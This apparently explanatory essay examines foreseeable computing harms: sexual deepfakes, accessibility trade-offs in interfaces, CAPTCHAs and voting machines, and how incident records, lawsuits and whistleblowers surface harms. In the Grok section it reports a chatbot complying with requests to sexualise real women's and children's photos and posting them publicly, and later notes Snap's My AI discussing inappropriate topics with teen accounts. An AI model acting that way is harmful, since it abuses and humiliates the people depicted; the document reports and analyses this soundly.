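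The first large count of deepfakes suggested that most makers had little interest in politics. In 2019, the security company Deeptrace reported in *The State of Deepfakes* that it had found 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as seven months earlier. About 96% were pornographic. According to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, every pornographic video the company examined showed a woman, compared with 39% of the non-pornographic ones it analysed on YouTube. Reporting the results, Cox wrote that people were still using deepfakes for their original purpose, "to target and harass women".

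Deeptrace sold tools for detecting deepfakes, so it had an interest in making the problem look large, though no obvious interest in exaggerating the share that was pornographic. It counted only videos on the open web, so it would have missed privately shared material and the still images that "stripping" apps produced. The true share of sexual material may therefore have been even higher.

More recently, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted the tools and found almost 35,000 downloadable image models that people had adapted to imitate a particular person. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the subjects of 96% of the models, and they ranged from global celebrities to people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Making such a model could take as few as 20 pictures of someone, whereas Suwajanakorn and colleagues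 had needed 14 hours of video. The targets were still overwhelmingly women after the technology had changed almost completely. The figures don't measure how many images people made or how many women they harmed, and they can't be compared directly with Deeptrace's count.

The political fears were reasonable, and some forgeries of politicians have appeared. But these fears have dominated discussion even among people who study the side effects of research. When Do and colleagues gave deepfakes as an example of computing research gone wrong, they wrote that deepfakes had "fostered the spread of disinformation" and did not mention sexual images.

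Forged speeches and pornographic deepfakes need different remedies. A detector or label that exposes a forged speech makes viewers less likely to be misled. A label helps a woman in a pornographic deepfake much less, because the people who watch such videos often know they are fake, and she can still be humiliated, harassed and harmed in her work. When the face-synthesis researchers did discuss misuse, they offered detection, which suits the deception they had in mind but does little about the pornography that was already spreading.

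### Why the software's developers felt unable to stop it

The people who maintained the free software knew how others were using it. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, interviewed 11 people involved in one open-source deepfake project, including developers, moderators and users. The project had grown from the code first posted on Reddit. All the interviewees were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, and they had typically been involved for about two years. Widder and colleagues chose the project because it took an unusual public stand on ethics. Its leaders said they would not support sexual or other unethical deepfakes, and they banned people who came to its forums for help with them.

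Even so, most of those interviewed thought they could do very little about misuse. They pointed to the software's licence, which lets anyone use the code for any purpose. One leader said, "We can't prevent people from getting access to a software". He was right that the project could not realistically change the licence, because that would have required the agreement of many anonymous past contributors. But he spoke almost as if the licence had never been a choice, although he had helped choose it.

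The developers had also considered adding a filter to block pornography, or a watermark to mark videos as fake. They decided that this would be pointless because anyone can remove such features from open-source code. One leader feared that a filter would make matters worse, because users would move to a copy of the software without it and form a separate community with no rules or moderators.

Other arguments were more general. Several people said that the technology would spread whatever they did, since competing programs already existed. Others thought that the user was entirely responsible, and compared themselves to the makers of paint or of Photoshop. Some argued that more deepfakes would help by teaching the public not to trust video. Another argument in the interviews was that amateur deepfakes were too unconvincing to raise ethical problems. These last two arguments again assume that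 the harm is deception.

The argument about filters is the strongest of these, but it proves less than the developers thought. One developer said that people who want to make abusive pornography usually don't care how the software works and "just want the end result". He thought a filter would stop many of them, even though good programmers could remove it. This seems right, because most people would not have the skill to remove a filter, and the history of deepfakes up to that point had largely been one of people making the technology usable without expertise.

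The project's leaders adopted some of their ethical policies partly to repair its reputation, after Google had removed it from search results and GitHub had put it behind a login page. One leader told Widder and colleagues that he sometimes learned about pornographic uses from users' crash reports. He tried not to read those details, because he wanted to use the reports to improve the software.

The eleven volunteers easily foresaw a harm but kept improving the tool that caused it. They were probably more concerned about misuse than most open-source developers, which makes this result more discouraging, though eleven people from one project cannot represent all such developers. Widder and colleagues distinguish harms caused by flaws in the software from harms caused by people using it as designed. Open code helps with flaws because anyone can inspect it and point them out. But it makes harmful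 use harder to prevent, and it doesn't show outsiders who is using the software or for what.

### The law and the Grok images

The law now focuses on the people who publish sexual deepfakes and the websites that host them. The Take It Down Act, which became US federal law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or computer-generated. The crime is punishable by up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult. Websites and apps that host users' posts had a year to set up a way for victims to complain. They must now take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this part of the Act.

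The Act gives victims a remedy that does not depend on finding whoever made the image. However, it mostly helps after somebody has published the image, and the Act itself does not ban creating a sexual deepfake of an adult or distributing software to make one.

Around the start of 2026, users of X began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit them so that the women appeared undressed or in bikinis. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly, where the woman and her followers could see them. Some of the images showed children. Users could now make a sexual deepfake by typing one sentence, and the company that supplied the model also ran the website where the images found an audience.

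X restricted Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers, then announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures to put real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, California's attorney general opened another two days later, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. In February, a British law took effect that makes it an offence to create, or ask someone else to create, sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent. It covers an earlier stage than the American Take It Down Act. The American law also defines intimate images in terms of nudity or sexual conduct, so it probably didn't cover many of the bikini pictures.

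Several of the excuses that Widder and colleagues heard do not apply to Grok on X. One interviewee pointed out that a company running a deepfake service on its own servers could filter what people made, because users cannot remove the filter. X's users could not have removed one either. The company could have refused these requests from the start, and it introduced restrictions within days once governments began to object. After eight years of sexual deepfakes, the harm was also not hard to anticipate.

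### What a researcher could have inferred in 2016

A researcher working on face synthesis in 2016 could not fairly be expected to predict Grok, but could have looked at how people already abused images of women. In 2014, hackers had stolen and published nude photographs of Jennifer Lawrence and many other actresses, and huge numbers of people had looked for them. Many American states had made it a crime to publish a former partner's intimate pictures. By 2015, both Reddit and Google had introduced policies on sexual images posted without the subject's consent.

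People had also been pasting actresses' heads onto other women's naked bodies long before neural networks could do it. Reddit had a forum for the results, r/CelebFakes, which The Daily Dot described when the first deepfakes appeared. There was therefore a known demand for fake sexual images of women, and a group of people already made them by hand. A technology that made realistic faces easier to fake was very likely to attract that group. Foreseeing this did not require special insight into neural networks, and the case fits the argument in the UCLA Law Review that a new technology often brings a familiar kind of risk.

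There is some danger of hindsight bias here. A researcher in 2016 could also have looked at past political forgeries and predicted political deception, as commentators did. Thies and colleagues had a particular reason to think of forged speech, because their system was good at producing it. To foresee pornography, they would have had to ask what the whole field was making possible and who was already trying to do it with worse tools. Still, a careful list should have included both sexual abuse and political deception, since predicting one did not rule out the other.

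It was much harder to foresee when and how the misuse would happen. That depended on one anonymous programmer deciding to share his work, on other hobbyists turning it into an app within about two months, and later on companies releasing powerful image generators. Nobody could have predicted from the abuse of the early 2010s that the number of deepfake videos would double in seven months of 2018 and 2019, or that a major social network would one day build an image generator into its replies.

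It is also unclear what a correct prediction would have achieved. Niessner's team did not release Face2Face to the public in 2016, but deepfakes still appeared the next year. Researchers might have done more good by warning the people who write the rules. Reddit's 2015 ban on sexual images posted without consent did not explicitly mention faked ones until February 2018, three months after the deepfakes forum opened.

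## How have advances in computing shut out disabled people, and what was traded against what?

Disabled people usually discover that software shuts them out the first time they try to use it. By contrast, deepfakes hurt people who had no contact with the researchers and may not have known the technology existed. Designers who take years to notice that their software excludes disabled people often did not ask them or did not act on the answer.

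Disabled people usually lose access as a side effect of designers pursuing another goal, such as making software easier to learn or keeping spam off a website. An *accessibility trade-off* is a design choice that serves some users or another goal, such as security, but reduces disabled people's access, or the reverse. Some of these trade-offs are unavoidable, but others exist only because nobody has paid for the engineering that would remove them.

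### The graphical interface

In January 1994 Henry Archin, blind since birth, interviewed for a customer service job at Wellfleet Communications in Massachusetts. The interview went well, but the company used Microsoft Windows, and no program could read Windows aloud reliably enough for him to do the work. He did not get the job. The National Council on Disability, a US government agency, tells his story in its history of the problem, *Guidance from the Graphical User Interface (GUI) Experience* (1996).

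Archin would have used a screen reader, a program that turns what is on a screen into synthetic speech or braille. On Microsoft's older system, MS-DOS, almost everything on the screen was text. The computer kept the characters in memory, so a screen reader could look up each line and speak it. Gregg Vanderheiden, who ran a research centre on accessible technology at the University of Wisconsin, said that getting at the text had been "as easy as rolling off a log".

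A graphical interface replaces typed commands with icons, menus and windows that people operate with a mouse. Many sighted people find this easier because they have fewer commands to remember. But the computer stores the screen as a grid of coloured dots, so the word "Save" becomes a pattern of dots, just as an icon does. A screen reader therefore has to collect the information before it is turned into dots. Mynatt and Weber (1994) describe how a screen reader tracks what a program does and which objects it draws, then uses this information to build a non-visual version of the interface. This version also needs new ways for the user to give commands.

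Developers therefore had to rebuild most of the screen reader. It needed its own record of which words, buttons and menus were on the screen (an "off-screen model"), a sensible order for speaking them, and keyboard commands to replace pointing. Windows programs also drew their screens in different ways, so a screen reader that worked with one could fail with another.

Judy Brewer, who ran a publicly funded assistive technology project in Massachusetts, told the National Council on Disability that about eight screen readers were on sale for Windows 3.1. Users rated the best two at about 80% effective, which she said was not good enough for someone whose job depended on a computer. During 1994 she took more and more calls from blind people who had lost a job or a promotion, or expected to, because their office was moving to Windows. She said the numbers were not huge, and nobody seems to have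 counted the cases properly.

People had been warning about this for nine years. Vanderheiden began raising it with blind computer users in the national organisations in 1985, and they often criticised him. Some told him to work on better speech for MS-DOS instead. They saw no reason for a blind person to want a graphical interface, and at the time no employer required them to use one. Blind workers recognised the harm as soon as their offices switched, but a designer who consulted blind users in 1985 might well have heard that there was nothing to worry about. Consultation works much better when people can try the product or are about to depend on it.

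By 1994, Microsoft could not say it was unaware of the accessibility problem. Officials of the American Council of the Blind said that they had tried to raise it but that the company was not listening. That August, the National Council on Disability brought advocates to meet Microsoft staff, who said that the problem was technically difficult and that the company did not consider itself responsible for solving it. Only one employee, Greg Lowney, was apparently responsible for accessibility at Microsoft. The advocates respected him, but he could not set policy.

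The advocates then turned to government purchasing. Section 508, added to federal law in 1986, required federal agencies to give disabled employees equivalent access to electronic office equipment. Agencies had enforced it weakly, but states that took certain federal grants also had to work towards complying. Massachusetts signalled that a multimillion-dollar contract would fall through unless Microsoft made significant progress by July 1995, and Missouri refused to buy Windows 95 for several months.

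In January 1995 Microsoft promised to add "hooks" to Windows that would let a screen reader get information directly from the system. The council could not establish which pressure had led to the promise, though many advocates credited the threat of lost contracts. A later episode supports their view. That November, Massachusetts officials learned that Microsoft had left an important accessibility job unfilled for more than ten months, and said they would consider this in future purchases. Microsoft filled the job within two weeks and added several other developers to the team.

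The hooks took nothing away from sighted users, who kept their icons. The trade-off was between blind people's access and Microsoft's time and money. *The rise of the graphical user interface* (Edwards, 1996) suggested that the threat was perhaps less bad than people had feared, now that adaptations existed. But the National Federation of the Blind's *Windows95* described "panic and despair" among many blind users in the late 1990s, while arguing that people often overlooked the advantages of modern operating systems.

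### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep out automated programs, which could otherwise open thousands of email accounts to send spam. In the original version, from Carnegie Mellon University, the user types distorted letters shown in an image. Web designers normally make an image accessible by attaching a written description for screen readers, but here a spammer's program could read the description too. Unlike the graphical interface, this kind of test involves a real trade-off between blocking programs and admitting people who use screen readers.

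The people it excluded soon objected. In July 2003, the news site CNet ran a story headlined "Spam-bot tests flunk the blind". That November, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published *Inaccessibility of Visually-Oriented Anti-Robot Tests*, by May (2003), which warned that the tests were a major problem for people with blindness, low vision or dyslexia.

Many websites added audio CAPTCHAs, in which a voice reads out letters or numbers over background noise. CNet had already tried Hotmail's version on four people with good hearing, and none could understand it. Bigham and Cavender (2009) found that audio CAPTCHAs were harder than visual ones, and the 89 blind people in their study solved only 43% of the audio ones. *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) repeats that figure and cites another study, which found a success rate of about 46% and an average time of more than a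 minute.

Some of this difficulty came from the test's controls rather than its security. A screen reader speaks each letter as the user types it, which can drown out the next letter in the audio test. When Bigham and Cavender gave blind participants controls designed for use without sight, the participants' success rate rose by 59% in relative terms.

Fanelle, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Blind and Human*, changed the task itself. They recruited 67 people with visual impairments, mostly in the United States and India, and compared a standard audio CAPTCHA with four new designs. They also ran most of the recordings through Google's speech recognition software to see whether it could transcribe them.

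| Task | Solved correctly | Average time | Recordings transcribed by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type the letters and numbers (standard) | 42.9% | 53.6 seconds | 0 of 3 |
| The same, with longer pauses | 76.2% | 35.4 seconds | 6 of 9 |
| Add and subtract spoken numbers | 89.2% | 31.7 seconds | 2 of 9 |
| Count how often one character occurs | 86.9% | 32.7 seconds | 1 of 9 |
| Count sounds of one kind, such as birdsong | 70.3% | 31.1 seconds | Tested differently |

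Participants did one standard test in each session but three of each new kind, so practice may account for some of the difference, though the new designs also did better in the first session. The new designs still compare poorly with visual CAPTCHAs, which Fanelle and colleagues report that people solve 93% of the time in an average of 9.8 seconds.

The pauses made the test much easier for both people and software. The counting tasks are vulnerable to guessing. With eleven possible answers, a program that guesses will be right about 9% of the time, and a spammer can try again. The standard test's perfect score against software is also weak evidence that it is secure, because the score rests on three recordings and other researchers had broken similar tests with high success rates.

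None of these designs helps deafblind people, who may be unable to use either the picture or the sound. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA*, an updated W3C assessment (Sajka, White and Cooper, 2021), also found that Google's widely used reCAPTCHA sometimes did not provide its audio test and instead displayed a message that the user's computer might be sending automated queries. This suddenly locked out blind people who had previously managed with the audio version.

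In their W3C assessment, Sajka and colleagues prefer methods that do not set the user a task. One is a "honeypot", a form field that people leave blank but automated programs tend to fill in. Another is a later version of reCAPTCHA, which scores how likely a visitor is to be human and leaves the website's operator to handle doubtful cases. Scoring could help deafblind people a great deal, but it gives Google more data about everyone, and a cautious operator may respond to a doubtful score with the old kind of test. The assessment also covers digital tokens, which let a person pass one test and then skip many others without revealing who they are. Sajka and colleagues find no ideal solution, and advise operators not to make a test harder than the threat requires.

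Advances in AI have since weakened the security case for audio CAPTCHAs. In *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested several AI systems on seven types of audio CAPTCHA. The systems solved Google's between 70% and 97% of the time. People solved only 23% of the recordings on the first attempt.

The 23% figure understates how well people did, because three people tried each recording and Ding and colleagues counted only the one who needed the most attempts. If the three were equally good and their results were independent, an individual success rate of about 61% would produce that figure. It is also not a rate for blind users, since the participants were 36 visually impaired people and 27 sighted ones. Still, a test that software passes at least 70% of the time keeps out few spammers for the trouble it causes.

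Ding and colleagues proposed a replacement based on an illusion. The user hears a clear phrase and then picks out a version reduced to a few whistling tones, which people can usually understand once they know what it says. People solved every recording on the first attempt, and none of the AI systems solved any. But the researchers did not test a system trained on this kind of sound, and newer speech models are better than the ones they used. *When Being Wrong Is Right* (November 2026) tested two more new designs on 50 people from a general online panel. Using the two together took a median of 81.7 seconds, so new audio tests are not necessarily quicker than the old ones.

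### Voting machines without paper

To vote, many blind Americans used to have to tell someone else which candidates they wanted. Rivera Ley, a blind voter in Maryland, described this to The Washington Times (2004): "It's like a party in there." After the disputed 2000 presidential election, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which gave states money for new equipment and required an accessible voting machine at every polling place. Many counties bought touchscreen machines that could read the ballot aloud through headphones, and Rivera Ley was about to vote by herself for the first time.

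Almost a third of American voters lived in districts that would use electronic voting machines in the 2004 presidential election, according to the digital rights group EFF (2004). Many of these machines stored votes only in their own memory. If a fault or a malicious program changed a vote after the voter had confirmed it, the screen could still show the right choice, and a recount would only add up the same wrong records.

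Security researchers therefore wanted each machine to print the voter's choices, so that the voter could check the printout and the machine could keep it for a recount. But blind voters cannot read a printout, so only sighted voters would get this protection. Some advocates also feared that the campaign would delay accessible machines or bring back punch cards. In Capital News Service's *Paper trail voting machines split disabled advocacy groups* (2006), James Gashel of the National Federation of the Blind called the paper trail "anti-disability voting" and denied that it made elections more secure. IT World Canada reported that a blind vice-president of the American Association of People with Disabilities interrupted a press conference by critics of electronic voting outside a hearing in Washington, and told them he had voted without help for the first time that year.

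The researchers were right that votes need a record that software cannot secretly change. The American Foundation for the Blind explained in its magazine that many of the disability advocates accepted the need for verification but wanted it to be electronic. That could work if a separate device did the checking, but it would not help much if the same machine read the vote back, because a corrupted machine could read out one choice and record another.

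Blind people disagreed about paper trails. The American Council of the Blind passed a resolution in favour of them, and Bob Kerr, of its Maryland branch, said he supported them because he had tested voting machines himself. In Volusia County, Florida, disabled voters opposed paperless machines and objected to national organisations speaking for them, according to the campaign group VotersUnite. Capital News Service reported that Diebold, the voting machine manufacturer, had given the National Federation of the Blind $1 million in 2001 to settle a lawsuit over cash machines. The settlement is a reason not to assume that the Federation spoke for all blind voters, though it came before the dispute about paper and does not show that the Federation's position was insincere.

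Some electronic voting machines did not provide the access that had justified buying them. In 2004, Dottie Neely, who is visually impaired, found that no machine in her county had a headphone jack. She cast her own ballot for the first time, but without the privacy of a booth, because poll workers had moved the machine out so that she could press her face close to the screen (Kingsley, *Blind voters don't see eye to eye with election officials*, 2005).

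*Accessibility and Auditability In Electronic Voting*, a journal version of EFF's argument, maintained that existing technology could provide both access and a paper record. One approach is the ballot-marking device, which lets a voter make choices by touch or sound and then marks or prints a paper ballot. A scanner counts the ballot, and officials can recount it by hand. The AutoMARK was an early example. Gashel argued that it was not properly accessible, but its manufacturer disputed part of his criticism.

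Ballot-marking devices largely reconcile the two aims, because blind people can choose their candidates privately and auditors have paper ballots to count. However, a blind voter still needs a machine to read the finished ballot, and has to trust that machine unless it is independent of the one that marked it. People who cannot use their hands may need help moving the paper to the scanner, which can compromise their privacy. If only a few disabled voters use the device and its ballots look different from everyone else's, poll workers may be able to tell who cast them.

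### A remedy that its users rejected

Most websites have accessibility problems, such as images without descriptions and menus that only work with a mouse. Fixing these usually means changing the site's code. An *overlay* is a plug-in that instead tries to adjust the page while someone is visiting it. In 2019, accessiBe began selling an overlay called accessWidget, with prices starting at $490 a year for a small site. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint*, the company claimed that adding one line of code would immediately make a site meet 30% of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the W3C's main accessibility standard, and that its AI would handle the other 70% within 48 hours.

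accessiBe's product seemed to offer website owners a way out of the trade-off between cost and access. The FTC alleged that the product sometimes failed to fix basic things such as menus, headings, tables and images. It also alleged that accessiBe had paid for articles that looked like independent reviews, and had sometimes asked the reviewers to leave out the word "sponsored". In January 2025 the company agreed to pay $1 million and stop making misleading claims, and the FTC made the order final that April. accessiBe said it disagreed with the allegations and had settled to avoid a long legal process.

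Blind people had complained about accessiBe's overlay for years before the FTC acted. Roselli (2025), in *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*, lists earlier coverage, including a 2021 Forbes article about the National Federation of the Blind banning the company from its national convention. The next year, the New York Times wrote in a headline that for blind internet users "the Fix Can Be Worse Than the Flaws". The Law Office of Lainey Feingold (2025), a disability rights practice, welcomed the FTC's action and called the overlay "a thorn in the side".

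Website owners bought the overlay, and most of them would never use a screen reader on their own sites. They knew the price and the promise of compliance, but not whether a blind customer could complete the checkout. Disabled visitors could tell immediately, so the harm during the four years between the convention ban and the FTC's order looks more like one that people ignored than one that nobody foresaw. The order deals with the advertising, and any refunds from the $1 million would go to the company's customers, but it does not require those customers to repair their websites.

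## Who discovers harms after release, and what does the record leave out?

A blind customer who cannot get past a website's checkout knows immediately that something is wrong, but many people never find out that software has harmed them. A patient cannot tell that a hospital's warning system should have caught her infection a day earlier, and a teenager who sleeps badly may not blame an app. Somebody else has to discover these harms, so the public record depends heavily on who looks for them.

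### Complaints, tests and leaks

In October 2023, a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that students had circulated AI-generated nude pictures of girls at the school. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) traces what happened next. One parent wrote to the others, asking them to join in demanding a better response. A group of parents then wrote an account of their dealings with the school. The police investigated but had no images to work from, although some students and staff had reportedly seen them in private chats. Complaints like these can expose a harm quickly, but they often come with little evidence that outsiders can examine.

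Journalists can look for a harm before anyone complains. In 2023 Snap put a chatbot called My AI into Snapchat, which many children use. Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post reported that the chatbot would discuss age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes this case. A reporter can run such a test without the company's permission, but a few conversations do not show how often real children had similar ones.

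Organisations also run experiments without the company's help. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, investigated what TikTok showed new users during the war in Ukraine. Within an hour of sign-up, their "For You" feed included false and misleading material about the war. This shows that the feed could show new users such material, but a new account is not typical, because TikTok has had little time to learn what its owner likes. Piccardi and colleagues avoided that problem on X by altering the feeds of people's own accounts.

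Some harms can be found only by examining many records. Richards and colleagues describe an algorithm that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers found that it made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. A nurse could not have learned this from one missed warning, because even a good algorithm misses some patients. The developer's spokesperson responded that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. That may be true, but a hospital would first have to know that the model was performing badly.

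Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has already found out. Frances Haugen, a product manager, left Facebook in 2021 with copies of thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the Wall Street Journal and to regulators. According to one slide, Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, which is a fair correction, but the finding is still worrying. State attorneys general began investigating after the newspaper reports, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

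### The trials over social media and young users

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that no employee has leaked. Hundreds of school districts, dozens of states and many families sued Meta and other social media companies, arguing that the companies had deliberately designed their products to hook young people. Some of the resulting documents appear in The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026). A Meta researcher allegedly told a colleague that Instagram "is a drug" and that "We're basically pushers". In a 2016 email about live video, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that telling parents about their teenagers' broadcasts would "probably ruin the product from the start". A summary of YouTube documents suggested that under-age accounts went undetected for an average of 938 days. YouTube called the slide "a cherry-picked view", and lawyers are indeed likely to choose the most damaging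 extracts.

In 2020, Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen ran a study called Project Mercury on what happens when people stop using Facebook for a week. Those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to court filings described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta then called off further work and concluded internally that hostile media coverage had tainted the result. KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege* reports that Meta disputes the accusation and says the method was flawed.

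Meta's objection has some merit. People who leave Facebook know that they have left, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and report that they do. But this is a reason to run a better experiment, which few organisations were better placed to do than Meta. Outsiders learned about the study five years later because school districts had sued.

The first of the Los Angeles test cases to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. On 25 March 2026, jurors found that Meta had negligently designed or operated Instagram and that this was a substantial factor in harming her. They found the same about YouTube. According to the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026), they awarded her $3 million in compensation and another $3 million as punishment because they found that both companies had acted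 with malice, with Meta responsible for 70% of each amount. Good Morning America reported that the jury split ten to two on every question. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July.

The verdict concerns one young woman and does not show how many others the platforms harmed. It also only partly establishes what Meta foresaw. The Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) has a single question on whether the company knew, or reasonably should have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous for minors. The jurors answered yes, which they could have done whether Meta anticipated the harm or carelessly failed to. They also found malice, which in California law means intending to injure someone or wilfully and consciously disregarding other people's safety, so they evidently thought that Meta had known of a danger and carried on. The finding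 does not specify which harms Meta foresaw, or when.

Meta lost in New Mexico as well. In March, a jury there found thousands of violations and set a $375 million penalty. In August, the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

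The largest case, brought by the states, opened in a federal court in Oakland on 18 August. Eight days later, Meta agreed to settle the claims of 47 states for up to $16.8 billion, according to court records cited in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026). Under the proposed terms, Meta will cap the time that children can spend on Instagram and Facebook each day and stop sending them notifications during school hours. The settlement ended the trial before Zuckerberg could testify.

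The next Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection. Meta settled first, leaving Snap as the only defendant, as Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reported. Snap settled on 2 November. Outsiders have learned a great deal from lawsuits that they could not have learned otherwise, but a company with enough money can end a case by settling before witnesses have explained the documents under oath.

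### How a report becomes a database entry

Volunteers and researchers collect scattered reports of harm in incident databases, which anyone can search. Sean McGregor started the best known of these, the AI Incident Database (AIID), with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation. He took the idea from aviation, where shared accident records have helped make flying much safer. He wanted product managers and engineers to learn from other people's failures in the same way. Teachers have also used the database in a machine-learning course.

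An incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID) is an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system is implicated. Contributors need only a plausible argument that harm occurred. Anyone can submit a press report through a web form, and editors review each submission before publishing it. They group reports about the same event into one incident and record who developed the system, who deployed it and whom it allegedly harmed. The database had 962 incidents and 4,743 reports when Richards and colleagues downloaded it on 10 March 2025.

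Most contributors have submitted one report, but a handful have submitted hundreds each. The most prolific are current or former editors, so their interests affect the contents. For example, seven incidents involve police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues warn that this concentration may partly reflect how many of the reports came from a small team of editors. One prolific contributor told them the search for articles about an incident ended when new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out.

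The other main hand-reviewed collection is AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). It also relies on public reports, mostly from the press, and accepts submissions from anyone. Its definition of an incident is narrower in one respect. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) quotes it as a "sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis.

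The size of the record depends heavily on how people compile it. Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 incidents involving children for their 2026 study. Only 47 came from the AIID and 141 from AIAAIC. The other 1,143 came from a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Li and colleagues left that monitor out of their own study because it compiles its entries automatically and uses a broader definition.

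### What the entries lack

Aviation databases are useful because professional investigators examine each accident. The AIID's editors have no investigators and must rely on news reports. One researcher identified 24 sources of risk behind the first pedestrian death caused by an autonomous vehicle, but he had detailed reports published by regulators. Leveson and Turner also needed lawsuits and regulators' files to explain the Therac-25. A programmer who read a newspaper story about the first Tyler accident might have learned that a machine had burned a patient, but not what was wrong with the software.

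To get better information from companies, the AIID's editors have since 2023 tagged reports that contain an official response from a developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues checked the 163 tagged reports, which covered 48 incidents, and found that 97% did not meet the database's definition of such a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners or legislators, while others quoted a company answering a journalist and often blaming someone else. Only five were official statements that a company had volunteered. Microsoft published one after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages, and a security company published another after its robot ran into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The companies promised to improve but gave no useful account of what they had learned.

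Richards and colleagues also conclude that knowing who is responsible does not make accountability more likely. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with tagged responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer were 9.4% of the total but 29% of those with responses. Nobody responsible could have responded in those cases, most of which involved deepfakes, so the tags must record other people's reactions, of which Westfield alone has 21. The figures are reasonable evidence of public anger about deepfakes, but weak evidence of whether anyone was held to account.

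Thin reporting may also distort conclusions about causes. Jiao and colleagues classified each child-related incident by the failure most directly involved. They attributed 779 to how people or institutions deployed, governed or used a system, 297 to misuse, 196 to the model's behaviour and 59 to the handling of private data. They infer that testing models before release cannot by itself anticipate the harms to children that appear most often in the public record. This is plausible, since a bully can still use a model that has passed every test. But journalists can easily see that a school used a tool badly, and can rarely see a flaw in how a company trained it, so press reports probably understate technical causes. The two people who classified the incidents also agreed only moderately about the type of failure, and Jiao and colleagues treat those results as provisional.

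Analyses of different sets of incidents can reach opposite conclusions about who gets hurt. Li and colleagues studied 499 incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, and found that most harmed people who had not used the system. They cite an earlier study of 639 AI incidents, which found that the great majority harmed the user. The difference may be real, because deepfakes usually hurt someone other than the person who makes them. It may also come partly from the methods, because the earlier researchers had language models classify the incidents, while Li and colleagues classified them by hand.

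### Slow and private harms

In 2025, an AI system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The incident was sudden, public and easy to describe, so it was very likely to make the news. Many of the harms that worry parents most are gradual, private and hard to describe.

Jiao and colleagues include the case of a 14-year-old boy who spent months in an increasingly close relationship with a Character.AI chatbot before he died by suicide. The relationship counted as an incident because he died. A child who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot and withdraws from friends, but never reaches a crisis, will probably not appear in any database.

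Among the 1,331 incidents, Jiao and colleagues classified 316 as sexualisation and 131 as sexual exploitation, but only 79 as addiction or compulsive use. They warn that this ranking describes what gets reported and does not show which harm is more common. Someone who set priorities by counting entries would have put compulsive use well down the list, although it was at the centre of the lawsuits that cost Meta $17 billion.

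The databases miss some harms partly because they define an incident as a single event. Li and colleagues point out that harms that build up over months or years, such as people losing the habit of critical thinking, are unlikely to appear in either hand-reviewed database. Social media's effect on political hostility is another example, because it can't be tied to a particular day. The AIID also draws almost entirely on English-language media, so it can easily miss a well-documented harm in Indonesia or Brazil.

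### Why harmless projects matter

Even with a complete record of harms, researchers who studied only cases that ended in harm would be *selecting on the outcome*. They could not see how often the same features led to no harm.

Suppose a university has run 200 computing projects, of which 10 caused harm. An investigator reads the files on those 10 and reports that 8 of them, or 80%, used personal data copied from the web. That figure leaves out the 190 harmless projects, 114 of which also used such data. Of the 122 projects that used it, 8 caused harm (6.6%), compared with 2 of the 78 that did not (2.6%).

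Projects with the feature caused harm about two and a half times as often as projects without it, so it makes sense to review them first if a review takes little effort. But the feature is a poor basis for predicting that any particular project will cause harm, because 114 of the 122 projects with it caused none. A university that banned the feature would have blocked those 114 projects to stop 8 harmful ones, and would still have missed the 2 harmful projects that lacked the feature.

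The difference might also be luck. If the feature had nothing to do with harm, there would still be about an 18% chance of finding it in at least 8 of the 10 harmful projects, because most projects have it. Even if the difference is real, the data may not be the cause. Projects that copy data from the web might be larger, for instance, and so have more chances to hurt someone.

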